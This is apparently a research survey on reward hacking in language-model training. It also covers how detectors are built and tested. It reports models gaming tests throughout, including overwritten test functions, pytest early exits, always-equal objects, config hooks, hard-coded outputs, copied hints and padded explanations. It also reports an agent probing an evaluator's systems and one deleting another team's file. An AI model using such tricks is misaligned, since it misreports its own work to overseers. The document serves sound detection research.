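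Some replacement functions did nothing, some printed results without comparing them to anything, and some checked only the examples in the problem statement. Others contained wrong expected values that matched the program's wrong output. In this environment, the function's name is enough to reveal an attempt, but a detector built without knowledge of the loophole has to detect that the function tests nothing useful.

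The model almost never did this before training. In an earlier version of the environment, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of responses, which would be about one response every four or five training steps, at 256 responses per step. Even so, the model found the loophole and began exploiting it within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79 percent of its responses to test problems were reward hacks, and another 14 percent were correct but also replaced the function.

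The share of rewarded responses that count as hacks depends on the definition. At most 7 percent of the responses could have earned the reward without touching the test function. Between 79 and 85 percent of rewarded responses were therefore hacks by the researchers' definition, while at least 93 percent used the loophole.

The model might have misread the prompt as asking it to write the function. In a single run with a prompt that explained more about how the function should behave, hacking fell, but only to about 21 percent, so confusion may account for some of it.

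The later version ran for 400 steps and repeated each experiment ten times, with the data in a different order each time. A run counted as hacking if exploits came to outnumber correct responses, or if the responses degenerated until few were correct. All ten runs without a monitor hacked. On an easier set of problems, where the model started at 49 percent, six of ten runs hacked, and the hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easier runs to 800 steps made almost no difference, which suggests that the easier problems prevented some of the hacking rather than just delaying it.

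Wong and colleagues suggest that correct responses on easier problems keep training directed at real solutions. The earlier GRPO examples point the same way, since an exploit gets a smaller advantage when more of the other attempts at the task pass. (Training with a monitor in the same environment is a matter for the section on what happens when the verdict is used in training.)

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacks from one problem to another. This is compatible with the rapid hacking in the LeetCode environment, where every problem has the same test-overwriting loophole and a model that finds it once can reuse it everywhere. Environments with many separate loopholes may be harder to exploit,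 so the speed of hacking in the LeetCode environment may not be typical.

### How common exploits are in frontier models

Published exploit rates for frontier models range from a fraction of one percent to more than half, partly because they use different denominators. A rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that are exploits, while a rate per success, which corresponds to the hacked share, counts only rewarded attempts.

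*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed on 41.5 percent of attempts but passed honestly on only 26.1 percent. Passes obtained by cheating therefore made up 15.4 percent of all attempts and 37.1 percent of successes.

| Study | What it counts | Rate | Per attempt or per success |
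|---|---|---|---|
| Kouremetis | Passes that involved cheating, cybersecurity tasks | 37.1% | Per success |
| Kouremetis | The same passes | 15.4% | Per attempt |
| Hamin and Edelman | Successful cheating, SWE-bench Verified | 0.1% by reading newer code, 0.2% by gaming the tests | Per attempt |
| Hamin and Edelman | Successful cheating, Cybench (cybersecurity) | 0.3% | Per attempt |
| Hamin and Edelman | Successful cheating, CVE-Bench | 4.8% | Per attempt |

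Kouremetis compares the 37.1 percent with CAISI's 0.3 percent for Cybench, but the two figures have different denominators. Per attempt, the rates are 15.4 and 0.3 percent, which still differ by a factor of about fifty. The studies used different models and different methods of looking for cheating, and Hamin and Edelman present their figures as lower bounds. Their models also date from 2025 or earlier.

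The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on the institute's cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 7.8 percent of attempts for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts to cheat, and the institute's monitor may have missed others. One evaluation was accidentally impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. Any reward on that task would have been false because it had no legitimate solution.

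The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan. It reports the share of attempts in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of attempts, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives further rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

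Gray Swan's scenarios go beyond coding, and it counts more than exploiting a verifier as cheating. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's cheating rates differ widely between models, but they cannot be used as the share of rewarded attempts that are hacks in a coding environment.

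Low rates may also depend on whether a model recognizes the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating in about 10 percent of attempts by Fable 5.2 and 30 percent by Opus 5.5 on a set of environments with planted shortcuts, well above Gray Swan's figures for both. In one of the environments, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in only a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but it gives a reason to doubt that a model's rate in a recognizable test matches its rate elsewhere.

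Other agents' behavior also affects whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions made passing the visible tests the condition for acceptance, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. These per-agent rates come from a setting designed to study imitation. They suggest that once one loophole is discovered, it can quickly become common where agents share their work.

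Explicit prohibitions reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. Kouremetis tested two prompts against cheating. The stricter one listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. The models' tendency to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web toward probing the evaluation's infrastructure, so a detector that looked only for web searches would have missed a larger share of it.

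## Loopholes in mathematics and other answer-checked tasks

A mathematics problem usually has no test files for a model to edit or project history to search. The verifier finds the final answer in the response and compares it with a stored reference answer. It can still reward a wrong answer, or a right answer that the model copied, guessed or reached by invalid reasoning.

### How an answer checker works

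Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and a response ends with "the probability is 0.50." *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes the usual checker as a program with three steps. It first extracts the final answer, here "0.50" and the period after it. It then normalizes the answer by removing the period and other formatting. Finally, it compares the result with the reference, for example first as text, then as a number and then with algebra software.

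Each step in checking an answer can produce a false reward. An extractor that accepts a match anywhere in the last sentence would reward "the answer is 1/2 or 1/3" if either value is correct. A normalizer that removes units would treat 5 meters and 5 kilometers as equal. A comparison that is too loose can accept wrong answers. If the reference answer is wrong, the checker rewards attempts that make the same mistake.

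Xin found that one of four checkers treated numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01 percent. When Xin tried answers that were off by one, the checker rejected all 1,081 whose reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference answer was 10,000 or more. The overall false-reward rate of 16 percent describes neither group. This flaw would never appear on AIME, a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

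Rule-based checkers more often reject correct answers than accept wrong ones. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, at least 99 percent of the mathematical answers these checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 7 to 14 percent of correct answers on average. Many rejections had trivial causes. Xin rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, and four checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of them. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures.

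When a checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, it doesn't add an exploit to the rewarded attempts. So with a good rule-based checker, most rewarded answers in mathematics are correct, and it is harder to tell how the model reached them than whether they are right.

### When a language model does the checking

Rule-based checkers are unreliable for answers in words or unusual notation, so some designers ask a language model whether the response matches the reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found such verifiers more accurate than rules on fixed sets of responses but easier to hack during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in which a language-model verifier accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none.

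Some of these false rewards require no answer. Acting as a judge, Llama-3-70B accepted a single symbol or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:" in 81 percent of trials on average, and GPT-4o did so in 15 percent. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94 percent of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

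Agents can find subtler loopholes. *Gaia2* (2026) describes training experiments in which an agent had to complete search tasks by writing its result through a tool. The agent learned to fill the result with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a general check on the result's style stopped this.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends checking answers with rules wherever rules reliably accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, and otherwise combining rules with a model. If a model must do the checking, the paper recommends one that outputs only a score over one that writes out its judgment. Verifiers that write out their judgments were fooled by simple patterns in up to 78 percent of cases, while those that only score stayed robust.

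### Errors that a policy can learn

Random errors, which a policy cannot learn to trigger, mainly weaken the training signal. Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction r of correct ones, in both cases at random. A correct answer then earns 1 − r on average and a wrong one earns f, so being correct is worth

1 − f − r

more reward. For the language-model verifier on MATH-500, f is 0.336 and r is 0.162, which leaves a difference of about 0.50. If its errors were random, training would still favor correct answers, but with about half the usual signal.

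Experiments with random errors give broadly similar results. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on MATH-500 with rewards reversed on 40 percent of questions, compared with 75.9 percent with accurate rewards. But tolerance varies by model, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent reversed.

The harm from systematic errors depends on how often the policy already produces the feature that triggers them, such as a keyword, and on how much extra reward that feature brings. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the policy did not adopt a keyword that earned a false reward only half the time, because the extra reward was too small.

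Attempts that exploit the same systematic grading error share the feature that triggers it, so a detector can look for that feature. Wrong answers rewarded at random have nothing in common except being wrong, so finding them means checking each answer again.

### Copied hints and lucky guesses

A checker that makes no errors can still reward an answer that the model did not work out. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built an environment where each mathematics prompt included the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. On a problem about counting the ways to arrange seven books under certain rules, the trained model wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 equals 48. The product is 96, but 48 was the correct answer to the problem.

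To expose this kind of copying, Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced the hint with a wrong number, so that a model would fail if it copied the hint but not if it solved the problem. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) used the same loophole and test in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. By training step 20, copying made up 92 percent of the behavior they measured. The fully trained model genuinely solved 5.7 percent of test problems, compared with 48.4 percent for a model trained without hints.

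A second environment from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* used a verifier that accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. The trained models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result, so the written reasoning could be sound even though the rewarded answer was wrong. A detector that looks only for bad reasoning would miss these attempts, while the copied hints would get past a check for wrong answers alone.

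A policy can be rewarded for guessing even without a hint or a faulty checker. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a random guess is rewarded one time in five. If the policy makes eight attempts at the question, as in the experiments by Wang, Pham and colleagues, the chance that at least one guess succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 percent. GRPO then reinforces the lucky attempt, including its reasoning.

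Wang, Pham and colleagues studied reward hacking on AR-LSAT, a set of logic questions from a law school admission test. They asked GPT-5 whether the reasoning behind each correct choice was sound. The share they counted as hacking reached 78 percent by training step 30. It is less clear that the hacking damaged the model, because further training lowered test accuracy only from 45.6 to 44.3 percent, or three questions out of 230.

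### Whether the designer wants the answer or the derivation

The verifier in these cases graded the answer correctly, so whether the reward was false depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer with flawed steps counts as a false reward if the intended reward covers valid reasoning. It does not if the designer only needs the answer.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, define exploits for problems where the derivation matters. A correct solution is an exploit if, at an essential step, it uses a method experts would not accept in place of the ability the problem tests. Solutions may use a different method from the reference solution, including checking every possible case. Stopping at the first candidate that fits is not legitimate unless the solution rules out the others.

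An example from Ren and colleagues shows how much the definition of an exploit depends on the task designer's purpose. The model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, searched the nearby odd numbers for primes and multiplied sequences of them until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as an exploit because a numerical search replaced the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer is right. Someone who needed the factors would call this a success, but someone testing number theory might not.

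### How often correct answers rest on invalid reasoning

Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to olympiad-level problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. Three language models voted on whether each solution was an exploit, and no model judged its own work. Among correct answers, the share flagged as exploits ranged from 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 percent for the much older GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both had about 21 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share was 23.7 percent among correct answers but 38.2 percent among all answers.

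Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the judges missed 39 percent of the exploits that human experts identified and flagged only 17 percent of the solutions that experts considered clean. This reasoning fails when exploits are rare, because clean solutions then far outnumber them and false alarms can exceed missed exploits. With those error rates, the two balance when about 30 percent of solutions are exploits, and below that the judges would flag more solutions than there are exploits. The 8.2 percent for Gemini could therefore be an overestimate. However, the judges flagged only 2.2 percent of solutions to easy problems, so their false-alarm rate clearly varies with the material.

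A second experiment told three of the models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent, but the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 percent. Most of the lost accuracy had come from flagged solutions, and the models mostly declined instead of finding a valid derivation. The instruction and the judges relied on the same expert labels, so the result supports the judges' consistency more than their accuracy.

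Other measurements define invalid reasoning more broadly, counting careless steps along with shortcuts. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 responses from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69 percent of correct answers. Qwen-2.5-7B, a relatively strong model, had the highest rate, possibly because its longer explanations had more room for error.

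In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 131 flaws by type in solutions that reached the correct answer. The solutions came from a small Qwen model trained only on whether its final answers were right. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. In another 15 cases, the model made an error that did not affect the answer. The 21 "miracle steps", in which the model suddenly wrote the correct result after confused or invalid work, look most like exploits.

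To find out where those results came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and took its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of those with other flaws. The researchers think memorization from earlier training probably contributed. However, the test is generous because it allows 64 candidates. It also shows only that the model could reach the answer without reasoning, not that it did so in the original response.

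Stronger models also reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, but less often. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which every correct answer from their small model had relied on flawed reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 did too. Because the questions were selected this way, these rates are not good estimates for ordinary problems.

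Problem difficulty seems to matter throughout. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning in correct responses to problems with different initial success rates. The reasoning was worse on problems the model rarely solved, and on some of them it stayed poor throughout training. Checking the reasoning is therefore most important for rewarded attempts at the hardest problems.

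### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

Judging whether reasoning is valid usually takes an expert or another model. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a program can expose shortcuts. The model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks the directions, so it also accepts an answer that just lists the eastbound trains ("train 0 is eastbound" and so on).

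Helff and colleagues tested each answer a second time after renaming all the trains and cars. Colors and other properties stayed the same, so a real rule still worked, but a list of the old names failed. They gave each model 1,000 tasks at four difficulty levels. Their counts can be used to calculate the share of answers accepted by the usual verifier that failed after renaming.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
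|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 0% | under 1% | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0% | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 17% | 83% | 96% |

GPT-5-nano found a real rule for only 3 percent of the hard tasks but submitted an accepted list for 74 percent, so nearly all its accepted answers were exploits. Difficulty alone does not explain the exploits, because GPT-5-mini at low effort solved just 8 percent of the hard tasks and never used the shortcut. At high effort, it solved 44 percent and used the shortcut to pass another 24 percent.

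Some lists were harder to recognize. GPT-5 once wrote one in the form of a rule, but its conditions named particular cars instead of their properties. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign that training may encourage models to conceal exploits. But the prompt asked for a rule, so the model may only have been following the required format.

They also argue that RLVR causes the behavior, since none of the models they classed as trained without it used the shortcut. That comparison is weak, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models known to have had RLVR did not use the shortcut either. Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual verifier as its reward and one with the renaming test. The two scores separated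 at around step 250 in the run rewarded by the usual verifier, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10, while it stayed near zero in the run rewarded by the renaming test.

The renaming test catches only answers that depend on names. A model could instead list the full description of every eastbound train, which would still pass after renaming without expressing a general rule. A gap near zero does not rule out that shortcut, but testing the rule on new trains would.

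### Training against a flawed check of reasons

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can compute exactly whether an explanation is right, which is not possible in most tasks. The model receives a request to an access-control system, described by ten features such as the user's role and the target domain. As its explanation, the model must cite the features that led the system to allow or block the request. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can check them all.

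A set of features is a *sufficient reason* if fixing their values guarantees the same decision, whatever the other features are. It is *minimal* if removing any feature breaks that guarantee. The exact reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with penalties for length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. If three features determine the decision and the model cites those three plus five others, recall is 1 but precision is 3/8, so the score before penalties is 0.55.

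Arunkumar and colleagues then trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each with a different verifier, for 150 steps. They also scored every attempt with the exact check, but did not use those scores in training. All copies started with a true reward of 0.731 on access systems outside the training set. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used for training | What it rewards | True reward after training |
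|---|---|---|
| Exact | Precision and recall | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language-model judge | The same, with a model reading which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |
| Outcome only | The correct decision, whatever the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Covering a minimal reason, with no penalty for extra features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Citing enough features to guarantee the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
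| Noisy, 15 percent | Precision and recall, after random errors in reading the cited features | 0.678, 0.648 |

The sufficiency verifier has an obvious loophole, because citing everything is always sufficient. The policy learned to exploit it, and the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the verifier's own score reached 0.940 on the test requests while the true reward fell to 0.667. Recall-only training produced the same padding. The noisy verifier lowered the true reward by a similar amount but caused no padding, and its own score was low, so the problem was visible in the reward curve.

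When the verifier checked only the decision, nearly every attempt was already correct and earned the full reward, so 137 of 150 training steps gave the policy nothing to learn from. Its explanations stayed about as good as at the start, while exact training improved them considerably. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues found that the outcome-only verifier preferred the worse of two explanations 50.4 percent of the time, no better than chance.

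They repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten further runs with other software, models and settings. In every run, the true reward ended below that of exact training, and in seven runs the gap was more than two standard errors. The loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and they could not explain the difference. Even the exact check establishes only which features determined the system's decision, not which ones the model used to work out its explanation, so a model could get full marks for reciting reasons it had not used.

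Padding can even look like an improvement. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the trained models on real access policies, the one trained for sufficiency still cited nearly every feature. Its precision tied for the lowest, but its combined score was the highest because covering every relevant feature outweighed citing irrelevant ones.

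## How rewarded attempts are labelled genuine or exploited

Training or testing a detector for rewarded attempts requires labels that do not come from the reward. Coding and mathematics tasks rarely allow the kind of exact check that Arunkumar and colleagues used, so researchers get labels from hidden tests, a second and stricter verifier, planted loopholes, impossible tasks, or people or models that read the attempts. Errors in the labels distort the detector's results. For example, if an exploit is labelled genuine, a detector that correctly flags it appears to raise a false alarm.

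### Hidden tests

If a task already has many tests, the easiest method is to withhold some of them. A program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one is a suspected exploit.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues compared three ways to detect reward hacking: hidden tests, checks for changed test files, and language models that judged whether each final program was a hack, a heuristic solution or a legitimate attempt. A person then reviewed the cases that any method flagged.

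Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI together wrote 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest programs. Four more hacks passed both sets of tests. One was the attempt in which Gemini edited the test script, and the other three came from *ambiguous* problems, whose tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. Hidden tests caught seven of the 11 hacks that passed the visible tests, and only half of the programs they flagged were hacks. They also missed three heuristic solutions by Claude Code, because the benchmark's tests covered the possible inputs poorly.

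The check for changed test files mostly flagged harmless behavior. On the unambiguous problems, it flagged Gemini's edit and five cases in which Gemini deleted the test script after its program had passed.

The language-model judges did better. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed no known hacks and wrongly flagged one legitimate program, which had an adjustable parameter. Over all problems, its false-alarm rate was 1 percent and it missed two hacks, or 16.7 percent. Both were programs for a problem with an incorrect test case. The judge received the problem and the program but not the tests, so a program that matched the incorrect test may have looked like an honest mistake.

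These miss rates could be too low because the researchers only spot-checked the programs that no method had flagged, so an exploit that evaded every method would usually count as genuine. Contest programs may also be easier to judge than larger projects. Gabor and colleagues note that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found the same miss rate on more complex tasks but a false-alarm rate of 4.6 percent.

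Some researchers define hacking as failure on hidden tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined features. They measured reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

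The difference between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests reflects both deliberate exploits and unintended errors, as two cases from Zhao and colleagues show. When asked to write a C compiler, Codex stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. The compiler passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. In the other case, an agent wrote a database that handled each type of query separately. It passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because the parts did not work together. Zhao and colleagues do not consider the second case deliberate, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The difference between the two pass rates therefore mainly measures errors that the visible tests did not catch.

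A failed check is much stronger evidence of an exploit if the original test covers the whole task. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models could edit both the file that stated the problem and the file that tested the answer. The researchers then checked each expression against the original problem. The unedited test was exact, so a wrong expression should pass only if the model had tampered with a file. Of 15,599 passing responses from o4-mini, about 1.2 percent were hacks by this measure.

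On ordinary coding problems, the same researchers no longer had an exact way to tell genuine attempts from exploits. They showed the model up to three tests, hid the rest, and asked GPT-5-nano to look for copied test values or constant answers.

### A leaky and a strict evaluator

Hidden tests change the inputs. A researcher can also keep the inputs and change how the tests run. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, ran each program through two verifiers, which they call evaluators. The *leaky* evaluator uses pytest, a common tool for testing Python code, and supplies the reward. It has three known loopholes:

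- **Early exit.** The program ends the test process with a success code before pytest can record a failure.
- **Always-equal objects.** The program returns an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so every comparison with an expected answer succeeds.
- **Configuration hooks.** The submission includes a pytest configuration file that makes failed tests appear as passes.

The *strict* evaluator loads the program in a separate process, calls the function directly on the same inputs and compares the answers as text. A program that exits early returns no answer and fails. An object that always compares equal has no advantage when answers are compared as text, and the configuration file never loads because the evaluator does not use pytest.

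Hu and colleagues label a submission as a confirmed hack only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. A search of the code finds at least one of the known mechanisms.
2. The submission passes the leaky evaluator.
3. The submission fails the strict evaluator.

If a program contains the known mechanism and the two evaluators give different results, the mechanism likely produced the pass. Both conditions are needed. The mechanism's code might never run, might not affect the tests, or might accompany a correct solution, and the strict evaluator may reject a program for reasons unrelated to cheating.

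This makes a positive label reliable, but a submission without one is not necessarily genuine. Submissions that pass the leaky evaluator fall into four groups.

| Known mechanism found | Strict evaluator | Confirmed hack | What the submission may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Fails | Yes | A program that earned its reward through the mechanism |
| Yes | Passes | No | A correct program with unnecessary exploit code |
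| No | Fails | No | An unknown exploit, or a program the strict evaluator wrongly rejects |
| No | Passes | No | A genuine success, or a program with hard-coded answers |

Hard-coded answers pass both evaluators because both use the same inputs. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen models in this environment, most of the programs that passed the strict evaluator contained hard-coded answers. Labelling these programs as genuine would train a detector to accept a common exploit. Adding hidden inputs to the strict evaluator would catch many of the hard-coded programs.

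Hu and colleagues manually checked 200 early exits and 200 configuration hooks that met their criterion, and confirmed all 400 as hacks. They did not audit submissions without the label, so their check does not measure how many exploits the criterion misses.

### Planted loopholes

Researchers can plant a loophole and record each use of it, instead of searching for exploits afterward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with text-based games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi. The agent acts only through a program that runs the game and provides a simulated file system.

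In single-player games, the agent may find a file that contains the solution, or source code that reveals a bug. The bug in Tower of Hanoi lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. With the bug in Wordle, the game accepts a word that is too short and fills in the missing letters correctly. In some two-player games, the agent can read the opponent's instructions or write text that the opponent will see on each turn. Each loophole has a fixed rule that checks every action and records a hack if the action matches, so the labels do not depend on a reader's judgment.

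Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games, in runs of three games in a row. On average, the models used a planted loophole in 17.2 percent of runs. They won 52.1 percent of the games in which they did not hack, so this method produces genuine successes as well as exploits. The hack rate also includes games that the models lost, so a test of detection among rewarded attempts would have to use only the wins.

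The record shows what the agent did, but not why, or whether the action helped. Opening the solution file counts as a hack even if the agent ignores the contents. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weak player may trigger a bug by accident. The game instructions did not forbid reading other files. However, in longer Wordle runs, models that had hacked once almost always hacked again, which is hard to explain as an accident.

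Making the loophole harder to use would probably give clearer labels. In the hardest setting, Roth and colleagues encrypted the solution and put the key in a different folder. An agent is unlikely to find the key and decrypt the file by accident. But models also hacked less often when the loophole was harder to use, so there would be fewer exploits to study.

The rules record only planted loopholes. If the original game has another bug, an attempt that exploits it gets the label "genuine". Roth and colleagues therefore do not recommend the method for complex environments that may already contain bugs.

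Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in the data for *BAITBENCH*. In one task, an agent had to predict a value for each row of a table. Many rows came from the same source, such as a single device, and the training and public test data shared these sources. The agent could therefore improve its public score by looking up earlier values from the same source. This shortcut did not work on a held-out data set with new sources.

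On the two tasks that required predicting a number, the median increase in prediction error on held-out data was 1.005 for runs that language-model judges labeled as hacks and 0.012 for the others. However, 72 percent of the runs without the label also did at least slightly worse on the held-out data, so using this increase to identify hacks would require a cutoff. The judges had seen the held-out scores, so the difference does not independently confirm their labels.

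### Impossible tasks

If no program that follows the task description can pass the tests, every pass must be an exploit. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) applied this idea in *ImpossibleBench* to tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, and SWE-bench. They had a language model change the tests to contradict the task description, and they instructed agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone. A *one-off* change alters one expected answer, so in the longest-run task, for example, "aabbbc" might have to give 4 instead of 3. A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires a different answer for the same input.

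The labels are correct only if the tasks are impossible. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues ran the official fix and an empty patch against the changed tests. If either passed, they discarded the task, which removed 8.8 percent of the one-off changes and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. They had no standard solutions for the LiveCodeBench tasks, so they did not check those tasks this way.

Researchers can use the resulting exploits to measure what share a judge catches. As judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86 to 89 percent of exploits on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, where tasks span many files, Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent.

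Some agents gave convincing justifications for the exploits that these judges missed. In one task, the fix was supposed to stop using two outdated option names, but the altered test required the program to prefer the value given under an old name. The agent followed the test and called this backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

This design's main limitation is that it has no genuine successes, so it cannot measure how often a judge wrongly flags one. A judge that flagged every attempt would catch every exploit and appear perfect. Zhong and colleagues also ran their judges on 2,300 passing attempts from the ordinary SWE-bench and 550 from the ordinary LiveCodeBench. These attempts had no true labels, and most of the flagged ones they read were real cheating, so the share flagged is only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

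If the two sets were combined to train a detector, every labeled exploit would come from a task with a contradictory test, and every supposed success from an ordinary task. The detector could learn to recognize the contradiction instead of the exploit.

Exploits on impossible tasks may also differ from those on solvable ones. Gabor and colleagues point out that many exploits on impossible tasks correct a wrong test, which breaks the instructions but is arguably desirable. They also found that GPT-5 hard-coded answers on four of their nine ambiguous problems, although it almost never cheated on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks when it had a full set of tools. They suggest that models are more likely to hard-code a valid answer than a wrong one.

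Agents cheated more on impossible versions of SWE-bench tasks when the original tasks were easy, whereas in the games that Roth and colleagues studied, hacking generally increased with difficulty. A detector's recall on impossible tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of its recall on tasks that are hard but possible.

### Human and model annotation

People or language models can also read each attempt and decide whether it is an exploit. Researchers often report how well two readers agree using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

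kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a benchmark of artificial coding sessions generated by Claude Opus 4.5. Three software engineers reviewed the sessions, and their agreement on whether a session contained a hack had a kappa of 0.776. They accepted about 81 percent of the sessions, leaving 517, of which 249 contained no hack. They rejected more sessions in subjective categories, such as code that manipulates a measure of its own complexity. Removing these sessions makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably also makes the benchmark easier than real detection.

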